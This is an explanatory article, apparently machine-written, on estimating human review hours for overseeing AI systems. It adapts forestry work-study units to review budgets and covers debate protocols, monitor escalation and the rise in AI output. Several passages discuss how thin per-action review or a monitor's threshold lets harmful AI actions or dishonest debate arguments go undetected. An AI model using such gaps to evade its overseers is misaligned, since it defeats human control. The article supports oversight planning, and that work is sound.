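# Productive hours and raw labour hours in budgets for human review of AI

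## What a review budget is and which hours it counts

A review budget is the human working time that an organisation sets aside for checking what its AI systems do. A reviewer may, for example, read the record of a session in which an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) worked on a company's files. Other reviewers may approve or refuse an agent's request to run a command, judge a proposed change to software, or decide which of two AI systems made the better argument. Each item given to a reviewer is called a case. There are usually far more possible cases than people can read, so someone has to decide how many to review and how long each review may take.

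The natural unit for that decision is the hour, but hours on shift can differ from hours spent reviewing. A reviewer who works from nine to five may be paid for all eight hours but read cases for only five or six of them. Foresters met the same problem long ago, because they have to predict how long an expensive machine will need to clear a stand of trees. They named the different kinds of hour and measured the differences between them.

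### Oversight as a question of quantity

According to *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on putting AI agents to work in companies, the idea of supervision as a costly resource that needs a budget comes from research on scalable oversight. Scalable oversight means methods that let people judge AI work that is too plentiful or too difficult for them to check unaided. Such methods are needed because oversight that depends mainly on humans does not scale, as *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out. In the current arrangement the post describes, people label a model's behaviour as good or bad during training, sometimes with a chat assistant's help, and the training process pushes the model towards the behaviour they approved. Researchers then test the model for faults.

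The proposed remedies use AI to extend human judgement. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a person decides which one won. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives those to AI assistants. LessWrong's *scalable oversight* entry lists both, along with arrangements in which groups of weaker AI systems supervise a stronger one. A protocol is any set procedure that combines AI help with human judgement to reach a verdict. Many protocols run an automated check first and escalate only some cases, which means sending them to a person.

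*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) sets out two definitions of scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues, who brought the term into AI safety in 2016, wrote about making good use of limited amounts of human oversight. By 2022 the emphasis had moved from how much people can check to whether they can check it at all. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman and colleagues, 2022) described the problem as supervising systems "that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task".

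Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024) that oversight should be treated first as a problem of quantity. He says most discussions picture an extremely powerful AI whose actions have subtle properties that no human can understand. He thinks a more central situation is one in which AI systems take a great many actions, and a person could eventually understand any one of them, but enough investigation would take more time than anyone can spare. On this view, an oversight method should reduce the human time needed to reach a good verdict.

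A developer who must oversee many actions has to decide, explicitly or by default, how much labour each one gets. This budget per action determines how subtle a problem the reviewers can catch. Suppose a project has 10,000 hours of review available in a year and its agents take a million actions that need review, so each action gets 36 seconds. If a skilled auditor would need two days to find a hidden flaw in a piece of code, these reviewers are no more likely to find it than a flaw no human could ever find. Shlegeris grants that the distinction between flaws too expensive to find and flaws impossible to find disappears for the very subtlest actions, because checking them would cost more than the developer's entire budget. But he expects much of the danger to come from early transformative models that are not very much smarter than people. It seems implausible to him that a dangerous action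 by such a model would escape reviewers who had the project's entire budget to spend on it, but very plausible that it would escape reviewers working within the budget available in practice.

The review time to budget depends on what it means to "understand" an action, which was discussed under the post. One reply gives the example of an AI that has to fix a bug and does so by writing code, running tests in a sealed-off environment and submitting the change. The reviewer must rate the change and work out whether it does harm, for instance by opening a security hole. To do that, the reviewer needs to know what the change was for, how the surrounding code works and which tests the AI added, but not what the best possible fix would be. This requires less understanding than doing the work oneself, but reviewing unfamiliar code can still take a long time.

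Two years of evidence mostly support Shlegeris's view. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026) explains that code used to be slow to write and quick to read, so experienced engineers could keep up with what their junior colleagues produced without anyone having to plan for it. Agents have ended that balance. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in real productivity, but they do measure how much a reviewer has to read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week just to read everything their agents wrote, not counting time to judge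 it.

The picture is similar outside the company. Bodkin and colleagues studied code review in open-source AI projects belonging to 224 organisations. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%, while human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with detectable AI use and to 46% on the rest. Together, these figures imply that the total number of comments stayed roughly the same or rose a little, as one would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention to divide among more code. This is only a loose check, because the output and comment figures describe different sets of changes, and a low comment rate can also mean that the code was repetitive or good. The result does fit their view that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before that output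 exceeds expert understanding. They also found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production, so for now most review depends on people reading the output. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

The same paper reports a result from *READY or Not* that shows why the amount of human review needs to be measured separately from accuracy. Two AI systems working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. To bring each up to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. On a thousand tasks, that is 392 human reviews against 296.

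### Throughput, latency and the size of the budget

Shlegeris adds a distinction that he calls minor but that matters a good deal when scheduling reviewers. For a fixed quality of judgement, oversight can fail because throughput is too low, so the budget doesn't cover enough verdicts, or because latency is too high, so the verdicts arrive too late. High latency leaves an agent idle while it waits for permission to take a risky step. It also harms training when a model learns continuously from human verdicts that lag behind what it is doing.

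A team can review enough cases and still respond too slowly. Ten people who clear a thousand cases every week, each within two days of its arrival, may be enough to audit finished work but too slow for an agent that needs an answer in ten minutes. Adding staff to the day shift would increase the number of cases reviewed, but it would not speed up the response to a request that arrives at midnight.

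A plan for human review needs to measure latency in calendar time and throughput in working time. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reads Anthropic's workforce study as showing that the company's agents spend more time waiting for human input than getting work done. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, a news report for Fortune, attributes 80% of the delays in agent sessions there to waiting for people. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, objects that measuring idle agents by the wall clock counts a person going home for the night as a bottleneck. This objection is fair if the question is how well people used their working day, but not if it is how long an agent waited, because the agent's task made no progress overnight.

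For throughput the budget comes down to one comparison. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on fields such as patent examination where AI lets anyone submit more than officials can read, writes it as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time that one output takes at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available in that period at the same depth. If the left side is larger, the ratio C/(V × L) falls below one, and some outputs go unread or all of them get a thinner reading. Either way reviewers find a smaller share of the errors. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, and the interesting part lies in measuring its terms, but as bookkeeping it is hard to dispute. It also has support from patent offices: when a promotion cuts the hours an examiner gets for each application, the examiner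 searches less and grants more patents, and the granted patents are on average less valid.

A planner usually gets L by timing people while they read cases and C by adding up the shifts on a rota, so C includes working time that L leaves out. Suppose a team has a thousand cases that take six minutes each, which makes 100 hours of reading, and a rota with 100 hours of shifts. The budget balances on paper, but if people spend 72% of their shifts reading cases, the rota supplies only 72 hours of reading. The team must then either leave 280 cases unread or cut each reading to about four minutes and twenty seconds. The 72% comes from forestry, and the rest of this section explains what it does and does not include.

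### Man-hours and forestry's finer units

The oldest unit for this sort of estimate is the man-hour, one hour of one person's labour. Strictly, it counts only uninterrupted work, and the manager adds time for meals, rest and other interruptions afterwards. A report that takes twenty man-hours to write will therefore take one person more than twenty hours to finish. In everyday use, people also calculate man-hours by multiplying the number of staff by the length of the working day, which includes breaks and meetings.

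One estimate can use both kinds of hour. Bodkin and colleagues propose a trial of "comprehension audits", meetings in which AI developers must explain their own work to independent auditors without AI help. They count 132 person-hours for the laboratory's staff (22 audits, with four people spending ninety minutes at each), which covers only time in the meetings. They count about 1,000 person-hours for the two auditors, which covers three months of full-time work by both, including breaks. Each number is sensible for its purpose, but adding them or dividing one by the other would mix hours of pure work with hours of employment.

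Foresters in Central Europe avoid confusion about which hours count by writing the rule into the unit. Stampfer and Steinmüller (2001) used two such units in *A New Approach To Derive A Productivity Model for the Harvester*, which set out to predict the output of a tracked tree-harvesting machine on steep Austrian slopes. A productive system hour without delays, written PSH0, counts only work. A PSH15 hour also includes delays shorter than 15 minutes each. The 15 limits the length of a single delay, so an hour of PSH15 may contain several short delays or none, rather than a fixed 15 minutes of rest. The word "system" also matters, because PSH15 relates output to the productive time of the whole operation rather than the machine alone, as Schweier, Perry and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lessons Learned from a Case Study in Switzerland*, where they still use the unit for hauling logs by overhead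 cable.

A scheduled hour is broader than both units because it counts any hour a person or machine is on shift, whether or not any work is going on. Paid hours are broader still, since they also include leave, holidays and training. The number of scheduled hours in a paid year is part of the estimate of what a team can supply. In review work, the equivalent of PSH0 is the pure review hour, which is one hour of uninterrupted reading and judging of cases.

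The correction confuses people because the number of hours and the output per hour move in opposite directions. An hour of PSH15 includes less real work than an hour of PSH0, so the same job takes more PSH15 hours, and more scheduled hours still. Output per hour falls in the same order. The Austrian harvester processed 22 cubic metres of timber per PSH15 when the trees averaged 0.6 cubic metres. Stampfer and Steinmüller put a factor of 1.35 between the two units, so that equals roughly 30 cubic metres per PSH0. A buyer who saw 30 in one brochure and 22 in another might choose the first machine, even though both figures could describe the same one.

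### Sorting a reviewer's day

Counting hours consistently requires agreed categories. Forestry researchers settled theirs through their international union, IUFRO, whose working group on work study drew up a common vocabulary because studies from different countries had become impossible to compare. IUFRO's *Forest Work Study Nomenclature* (1995) divides total time, meaning all calendar time, into time away from the job and workplace time, which is another name for scheduled time. Neely's worker who has gone home for the night is in the first category. Workplace time is divided into work and non-work time, and each of those is divided again. The categories apply to reviewers with little adjustment.

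| Category | In the forest | For a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Productive work, main | Felling trees, cutting off branches, loading | Reading the case and reaching a verdict |
| Productive work, complementary | Positioning the machine, assessing the situation | Opening the logs, finding out what the AI had to do, writing up the verdict |
| Supportive work, preparatory | Planning the harvest, changing operators | Learning a revised rulebook, taking over from the previous shift |
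| Supportive work, service | Repairs, maintenance, refuelling | Getting a broken review tool or lost access working again |
| Supportive work, ancillary | Helping another machine or worker | Helping a colleague who is stuck on a case |
| Rest and personal time | Breaks, rests, personal needs | The same |
| Meal time | Breakfast, lunch, dinner | The same |
| Interference | Waiting for another task on which this one depends | Waiting for a test to finish, for an engineer's answer or for the next case |
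| Disturbance | Bad weather, visitors, injuries | A fire drill, a question about something unrelated |

Review teams will argue most about the line between productive and supportive work. IUFRO's description of productive work offers a usable test: it contributes directly to the task and typically recurs in a cycle. A step that recurs with every case, such as finding out what the AI was asked to do, belongs in the time per case. A training session on a new policy serves hundreds of cases, so it belongs under support. Writing up a refusal is productive by the same test, though a stopwatch study that stops at the verdict will miss it. Adjudication, in which someone settles a case on which two reviewers disagree, is also productive, but it takes another person's time.

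Support time deserves careful logging because it can grow unnoticed. According to Neely's account of the workforce study, the share of agent sessions at Anthropic devoted to "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22% in six months. The term covers managing other agents, writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output, so it includes both review and upkeep. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that the median employee there spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. A study that timed only case reading would miss those meetings, even though they take up hours from the same shifts.

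Interference comes from the work itself, such as when a reviewer has to wait for a test to run, while disturbance is unrelated to the work. A manager can reduce interference by reorganising the work, but can mostly just expect disturbance. An empty queue is a form of interference. It uses up scheduled hours without producing verdicts, though planners often deny that this is a loss because nobody is behind.

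Foresters also keep recorded times separate from planning figures, a habit worth copying. In *An international nomenclature for forest work study*, Bjorheden and Thompson (2000) distinguish observed time, which is recorded with a stopwatch, from standard time, the planning figure later derived from it. In their scheme, standard time never overwrites observed time, so a planner who changes an allowance can go back to the original record. A review team that logs only "hours per case, breaks included" has no such record.

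### What the harvester studies found

*Analyzing and Estimating Delays in Harvester Operations* (Spinelli and Visser, 2008) examines how much of a shift is spent on something other than the work. It pools 34 time studies of tree harvesters from 1998 to 2006, covering 692 hours of observation. The same lead investigator ran all of the studies with the same method, which is rare in this literature. Most took place in Italy.

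Delays took up 28.9% of scheduled time on average. Mechanical trouble accounted for 7.1 percentage points, and operator delays, which include rest, smoking, phone calls and personal needs, accounted for 4.7. The remaining 17.1 points were classed as "other", which covers waiting, interference, reconnaissance, refuelling and preparation. Productive work took up between 49% and 90% of scheduled time, depending on the site. Foresters call this share utilisation, but that word has a different meaning for queues, so "productive share" is the safer term for a review team.

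Spinelli and Visser count everything outside direct production as delay, including refuelling, repairs and preparation, which IUFRO would class as supportive work. The 28.9% therefore does not measure idleness. If a reviewer spent a morning learning a new rulebook, that time would count as delay under Spinelli and Visser's scheme and as work time under IUFRO's.

Of 2,151 delays, 94% lasted less than 15 minutes, and those short delays made up 61% of all the time lost. Using rounded averages, Spinelli and Visser show that delay-free work took 72% of scheduled time. If every delay under 15 minutes counts as work, as in the PSH15 convention, the share rises to 89%, although the work done in the forest is the same.

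With these two shares the conversion takes three lines. Start from 100 hours of pure work.

100 ÷ 0.72 ≈ 139 scheduled hours

139 × 0.89 ≈ 124 PSH15

139 − 124 = 15 hours lost to interruptions of 15 minutes or more

The same job is therefore 100, 124 or 139 hours long, depending on the unit. The common mistake is to add the 28% delay to the 100 hours, which gives 128 and leaves the plan 11 hours short. The 28% is a share of scheduled time, which the planner does not yet know. Spinelli and Visser recommend stating delays as an addition to work time for this reason. In their example, a log-hauling machine was on site for 20 hours. It worked for 8, broke down for 2 and stood idle for 10 because there were no logs to haul. Breakdowns took 10% of its scheduled time, which makes it look reliable. Measured against the 8 hours it worked, they come to 25%, which is the figure to use when planning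 for a site where the logs arrive on time.

### Why the factor does not travel

Dividing 124 by 100 gives a factor of 1.24 for converting pure hours to PSH15. Stampfer and Steinmüller used 1.35 for the same conversion. Schweier and colleagues timed a Swiss cable operation in which one round trip of the carriage took 9.50 minutes in PSH0 and 11.35 in PSH15, a factor of about 1.19. For a thousand hours of pure work, the lowest and highest factors give totals that differ by roughly 155 hours, close to a month of shifts for one person. All three factors describe mechanised logging under the same 15-minute rule.

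A planner should be cautious about the 1.35 because Stampfer and Steinmüller took it from Stampfer's earlier work on other harvesters and multiplied by it, without measuring delays on their own machine. This is normal practice and saves a lot of time, because researchers can measure work cycles in days, while delays are so erratic that a short study may miss the important ones. Spinelli and Visser objected that there was no general delay model to borrow from, only single values from particular studies.

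In Spinelli and Visser's own data, delays varied widely with the setting. For every 100 hours of productive work, harvesters lost about 21 hours to delays in short-rotation plantations and about 50 in natural stands. The comparison closest to review work is between "cold" decks, where the felled trees are already there when the machine starts, and "hot" decks, where other workers are still bringing them in and the machine depends on their pace. Cold decks lost 31 hours per 100 and hot decks 63, with nearly all of the difference in the "other" category. Reviewing last week's transcripts is like working on a cold deck, and answering permission requests from running agents is like working on a hot one, so a team that does both will probably need two factors. Spinelli and Visser call their comparisons indicative, since the original studies weren't designed to compare delays, and the hot-deck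 figure is based on seven sites.

A review team can use the same method to derive its own factor. It would time the pure work and log interruptions by cause and length, for long enough to catch the rare long ones. The figure of 139 is not a forecast for reviewers, because harvesters break down and need fuel, while review software fails in other ways and people who judge transcripts tire differently from people who drive machines.

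The order of the losses may carry over too. In the harvester studies, rest was the smallest of the three, at about a sixth of all delay, and most of the delay came from waiting and getting ready. The usual advice on man-hours is to estimate the pure labour and then add time for breaks. A planner who added only rest to 100 pure hours would have scheduled about 107 hours, when the job needed 139.

This result arises partly because Spinelli and Visser excluded the main meal and the moving of machines between sites from their figures. If each eight-hour day had also included a half-hour lunch, rest and meals together would have taken about 10% of the longer day, more than mechanical trouble but still well below the 16% for waiting, interference and preparation. With an hour for lunch, rest and meals would have matched that category, at about 15% each. So rest comes last only when lunch is excluded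 from the schedule, and a team whose rota includes paid lunches should count them before it uses the ranking. Time shares do not show how much rest reviewers need to keep noticing problems, which depends on fatigue.

Operators on hot decks rested less than those on cold decks, about 5 hours per 100 hours of productive work compared with 7. The difference is not statistically significant, but it would make sense, because a driver who has to wait for logs can take a break in the meantime. A reviewer waiting for a test to finish can do the same, so a planner who adds full allowances for both breaks and waiting may be counting some of those minutes twice.

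## Estimating how much human review a protocol needs

Naito's inequality multiplies the number of outputs by the reviewer time each one takes. A planner has to break that product down further, because few organisations send every output to a person, some ask two people to read the same case, and someone has to settle the verdict when the two disagree. The demand for review in a month is

demand = (cases produced × share sent to people × readers per case × pure minutes per reading) + (disagreements × minutes per adjudication)

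and dividing by 60 turns it into pure review hours. Readers per case is an average, so it equals 1.1 if one case in ten gets a second reader.

The running example is an invented company whose AI agents carry out 100,000 tasks a month. An automated monitor escalates 2% of them, and each escalated case takes 24 minutes of pure reading time. A second reviewer also reads 10% of the escalated cases. The two reviewers disagree on 50 of these, and each disagreement takes 36 minutes to adjudicate.

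First readings: 2,000 × 24 minutes = 800 hours

Second readings: 200 × 24 minutes = 80 hours

Adjudication: 50 × 36 minutes = 30 hours

Total demand: 910 pure hours

The company will need to schedule more than 910 hours of shifts to get 910 productive hours. Some errors in the estimate change the total much more than others. If adjudication takes twice as long as planned, demand rises by 30 hours, but if the monitor escalates 3% of tasks instead of 2%, it rises by 455 hours. Most of the measuring effort should therefore go into the share of tasks sent to people and the minutes per reading.

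### What each protocol asks people to read

| Protocol | What reaches a person | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | Every output, or a sample | Reading the whole output |
| Review with AI critiques | The same outputs, plus the AI's comments | Reading the output and checking the comments |
| Splitting a task into parts | The parts that AI assistants don't answer | Learning enough context to judge each part |
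| Debate | The debate, or one disputed step of it | Understanding the dispute |
| Monitoring with escalation | The cases that the monitor flags | Reading the record and working out whether the alarm was right |

Direct rating is the simplest protocol and usually takes the most reviewer time per case. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give the example of training a model to draft legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so an expert would have to read an entire contract carefully to produce one training label.

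AI critiques may shorten that reading by pointing to likely faults, but people then have to check the critiques. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about the AI code reviewer that OpenAI runs on all of its internal code changes, Trębacz (2025) describes several occasions when a comment looked wrong and it took an hour of digging to find that it was right. Asking the reviewer for every possible issue catches more faults but also produces more false alarms, which people must spend time checking. Trębacz's rule is that a comment is worth making only if the expected saving exceeds the cost of verifying it plus the expected cost of its being wrong. The planner can control how much time people spend checking comments by setting how many the AI may make.

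There is good evidence that AI help can improve verdicts. In the 2022 experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better on two question-answering tests than the assistant alone or the same people without help. But this is a gain in accuracy, and a planner can't use it to decide whether the 24 minutes should become 15 or 35.

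Splitting a task saves human time only if people judge few of the parts. Suppose reviewers divide a 24-minute case into six parts of four minutes each and need one extra minute per part to orient themselves. If people judge all six parts, the case takes 30 minutes. If AI assistants answer four and people judge two, it takes ten minutes of human time, plus the time someone needs to combine the answers. Debate is the limiting case, in which people judge only the one part that the opponent picks out as worth judging.

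### What the debate theorems count

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras model a task as a long series of steps, some of which depend on human judgement. One AI system, A, claims to have the right answer, and another, B, disputes it. In the simplest version, A states where the work stood at the halfway point, and B chooses the half that contains the supposed mistake. They repeat this on the chosen half until a single step remains, and a judge checks that step. A task of a million steps needs about 20 halvings. In another version, A writes out all the work, B points to the supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step.

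In both versions the number of human judgements stays the same however long the task is. The method is "doubly efficient" because it also limits the honest debater's computation to a little more than the task itself requires, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. Earlier theory assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so it did not show whether a real system could argue the honest side.

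These versions assume that people always give the same answer to the same question. To allow for inconsistent judgement, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require A to state how likely a person is to say yes at each step. If B objects, the judge asks people that question repeatedly and compares the share who say yes with A's figure. The number of judgements grows with K², where K measures how strongly the final answer depends on small shifts in those probabilities. With K = 1, a shift of one percentage point in every judgement moves the probability of the final answer by about one point at most. If K stays fixed as tasks get longer, the number of judgements also stays fixed.

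A constant can still be very large. The published protocol calls for 192 × d² × log 100 samples, where d is 150 times K, rounded up. For K = 1 and a natural logarithm, that is about 20 million judgements of one step. Constants in proofs of this kind tend to be loose, and the team's computer-checked version uses different ones, so 20 million isn't a sensible figure to budget for. But the theorem doesn't show that a small number would be enough. It also guarantees the right result only 60% of the time, and reaching 99% from that guarantee alone would take the majority verdict of about 130 debates.

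The theorem counts judgements, which can take different amounts of time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate their method with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. B objects when A leaves out a particular study as flawed, and human raters then judge whether the study really has that flaw. Raters answer this one question instead of assessing the whole review, but each may have to read much of the study to do so. In the demand formula, debate reduces how much people read, but someone still has to measure the minutes per reading.

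Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, use a smaller unit, the number of bits a judge must inspect. For a calculation of a million elementary logical operations, 23 bits are enough. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which operation debater B disputes, then checks that operation's claimed result and two inputs. The bit count doesn't give the review time, since a human judge also has to understand what a disputed clause means. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends the theory to protocols with one AI system instead of two debaters.

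All of this assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that a person with enough time could verify the task by reading every step. A planner should check both assumptions. If either is false, a dishonest debater may be able to produce an argument whose flaw the honest one cannot find in a reasonable time, and B then has no flaw to point out. The human judgements are also made during training. Once the system is in use, its users accept A's answer unless B points out a flaw, so an organisation that sends those objections to people needs to estimate how often B will object.

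### How long one reading takes

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, report one of the few measured times for work similar to reviewing agent transcripts. Three experts on AI agents worked through 184 logs of tasks that teams of agents had failed. For each log, they identified the agent and the step responsible for the failure and explained why. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or 84.3 hours in total, which is about 27 minutes a log. Much of the work involved checking things outside the log. If an agent had failed to find something on the web, for example, the expert had to visit the same sites to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

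The 27 minutes may cover more than one reading. One expert first labelled each log, the group then discussed the labels that expert was unsure of, and finally each expert reviewed another's labels. If the hours include all of that, which seems likely for a labour total, 27 minutes is the time needed to reach final labels for a log, and a single reading took less. A planner who treated it as the time per reading and then added time for second readings and adjudication would count some work twice. The experts also knew that every task had failed, whereas a reviewer of live agents has to decide when to stop looking for a fault that may not exist.

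A team that times its own readings should budget from the mean. Suppose 90 of every 100 cases take ten minutes and the other ten take two and a half hours. The mean is 24 minutes, as in the running example, but the median is ten, and a plan based on the median would allow 333 hours for first readings that take 800. Trębacz's hour spent on a single comment suggests that such long cases occur in code review, and a short pilot could easily miss them.

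### Many quick readings or a few careful ones

The time per reading is also partly a choice. The same 800 hours would allow 2,000 readings of 24 minutes or 8,000 readings of six minutes. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice for the labels used to train a model. They priced a correct label at $1 and a weak label, which was often wrong, at $0.10. They trained a language model to answer yes-or-no questions, first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones, and varied how they split the money between the two.

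Buying only weak labels worked best with a budget of $64 or less. A mixture worked best between $256 and $512, and buying only good labels worked best from $1,024 upwards. On three of the tasks, the best accuracy rose from 70% with $65 to 77% with $257 and 87% with $4,097. At $257, about nine labels in ten were weak, so roughly half the money was spent on each kind. Weak labels help at the start because they are right more often than not, which moves the model in the right direction. Once the model has learned what it can from them, additional money is better spent on correcting their mistakes.

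The dollar thresholds won't apply to a review team, because the weak labels came from a small language model instead of hurried people, and larger models needed far fewer labels. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, reached 92% on a multiple-choice test after training on ten good labels.

The purpose of the review matters more than the prices. Errors in training labels can partly cancel out over thousands of examples, but when a reviewer decides whether an agent may delete a database, good verdicts on other cases don't correct a mistake on that one. Shlegeris points out that the time per action limits how subtle a fault reviewers can catch, and that limit fully applies to such decisions. So a team that reviews both training data and live actions has reason to set separate reading times for them.

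### What share of cases reaches a person

An automated monitor can keep the share of cases sent to people very small. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI described how it monitored its internal coding agents. Its most capable model at the time read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning. Over five months it read tens of millions of records, and about 1,000 cases were escalated to people. Even if "tens of millions" meant only ten million, that is one case in 10,000. At 24 minutes each, the roughly 200 cases a month would take 80 pure hours, half of one person's working time. If the monitor had escalated 2%, as in the invented company, five months of records would have needed at least 80,000 hours of reading instead of 400.

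OpenAI aims to have a person look at the more serious cases within 30 minutes. This target limits latency but doesn't change the pure hours.

The developer chooses how suspicious a record must look before the monitor escalates it, so the monitor may escalate a low share of records even when many are bad. The count of escalations doesn't include the bad cases that the monitor missed, so people have to read a sample of the other records to estimate those, which adds to the demand for review.

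*READY or Not* offers a way to choose the threshold from data. In its test, 16 AI systems answered 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured after a scan, and each system stated how confident it was. Answers below a chosen level of confidence went to a human reviewer. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those answers, and h is the share of reviewed cases that people get right.

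The formula explains why GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review than Claude Sonnet 5, although the two were almost equally accurate. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to whether its answers were right. In the half of the cases where each system was most confident, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 79.2%. A monitor or agent whose confidence better predicts its accuracy therefore saves human labour, even if it makes just as many mistakes.

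Some of that review was needed for statistical certainty, because the 76% target applied to a cautious lower estimate so that a system couldn't pass on a lucky sample. GLM-5.2, another of the systems, reached an estimated 76.2% with people reviewing only 10.9% of its answers, but it failed because its lower estimate was 72.5%. To pass, it would have needed people to review 32% of its answers, about three times as many. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different levels of confidence, and no threshold met the target on the data used to choose the threshold, short of sending every case to a person.

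The weak point is h, the share of cases reviewers get right, which *READY or Not* assumes to be 0.9 without measuring it. Under that assumption, no amount of review raised any system above 90%, and even a target of 85% required review of more than 90% of every system's cases. GPT-5.4 also depends more on good reviewers than Sonnet 5 does. Sonnet 5's threshold would still meet the 76% target if reviewers were right only 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4's would need them to be right about 81% of the time.

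### Second readings and adjudication

Teams use second readings either to measure reviewer consistency or to catch errors in individual verdicts. A sample is enough to measure consistency. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), ten graduate students judged records of AI agents operating a computer. For three of the agents, a second student independently read 30% of the records, and a third settled any disagreement. The first two agreed on whether the task was complete in 89.2% to 98.6% of cases, depending on the agent. In *What Should We Remove?* (2026), two reviewers read all 594 pairs of items in a check of training data. They agreed on 89.4%, and the other 63 pairs went to a third reading.

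The invented company's reviewers disagree a lot by those standards, on 50 of 200 cases, or 25%. At the 10.6% rate in *What Should We Remove?*, they would disagree on about 21, and adjudication would take 13 hours instead of 30. But a monitor escalates cases that look doubtful, so people should disagree on them more often than on an ordinary sample. The three experts in the study of failed agent logs marked between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain. A rate of 25% is plausible for hard cases, though a team should replace it with its own figure after a month or so.

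The 36 minutes for each adjudication allow one person to read the case and then both reviewers' reasons. A 12-minute meeting of three people also uses 36 minutes of labour. Zhang and colleagues chose discussion, and they continued until everyone was persuaded instead of taking a majority vote. A planner who allows that should also limit the discussion, because some cases stay in dispute however long people spend on them.

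Protecting every verdict with a second reading takes far more time than checking only a sample that way. If the invented company had two people read all 2,000 cases and they still disagreed on a quarter, the readings would take 1,600 hours and adjudication another 300, for a total of 1,900 pure hours instead of 910. Reading only the most consequential cases twice would take less time, provided someone can identify them beforehand.

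### Demand when AI output grows

The number of cases produced is the easiest term to look up but may go out of date the fastest. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests, or proposed code changes, as in early 2025. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

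The company mostly closed the gap by using less human review per change. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Multiplying these shares by the growth in output suggests that the number of pull requests with a written human comment grew by a factor of about 1.7, not much more than the number of reviewers did. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. Careful review seems to have been close to its limit already, with the extra work going into quick approvals.

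It is harder to establish whether this did any harm. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But He and colleagues point out that such measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to whether the code will be easy to maintain. Popular open-source projects may have even less human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of about 33,600 pull requests written by AI agents, although project maintainers may have read some without commenting.

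More AI output can also change the time each case takes. In interviews and a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers blamed their heavier review load on the number, size and quality of changes, and on authors who were careless with their submissions. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The evidence on repeated readings is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. He and colleagues found no difference in rounds when they compared changes by the same author in the same month and allowed for size. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance, but that is calendar time, so it doesn't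 justify adding 20% to the reading minutes.

If the invented company's agents produced 3.1 times as many tasks and nothing else changed, demand would rise from 910 to 2,821 pure hours. A team that previously had just enough reviewers and grew to 1.5 times its size could supply 1,365 pure hours. To make up the difference, it would have to escalate slightly under 1% of tasks instead of 2%, or cut every reading and adjudication to less than half its length. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go through without a human reader. Otherwise reviewers tend to make that decision themselves by approving individual changes quickly.

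## Estimating how much review a team can supply

The invented company needs 910 pure hours of review a month and employs eight reviewers on forty-hour weeks. It pays them for 8 × 40 × 52 ÷ 12 = 1,387 hours a month, but those hours include holidays, sick leave, meetings, handovers and breaks. A planner has to subtract all of that time before comparing the remainder with the 910. Without the subtraction, the team would appear to have about a third of its time to spare.

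### From paid hours to hours at work

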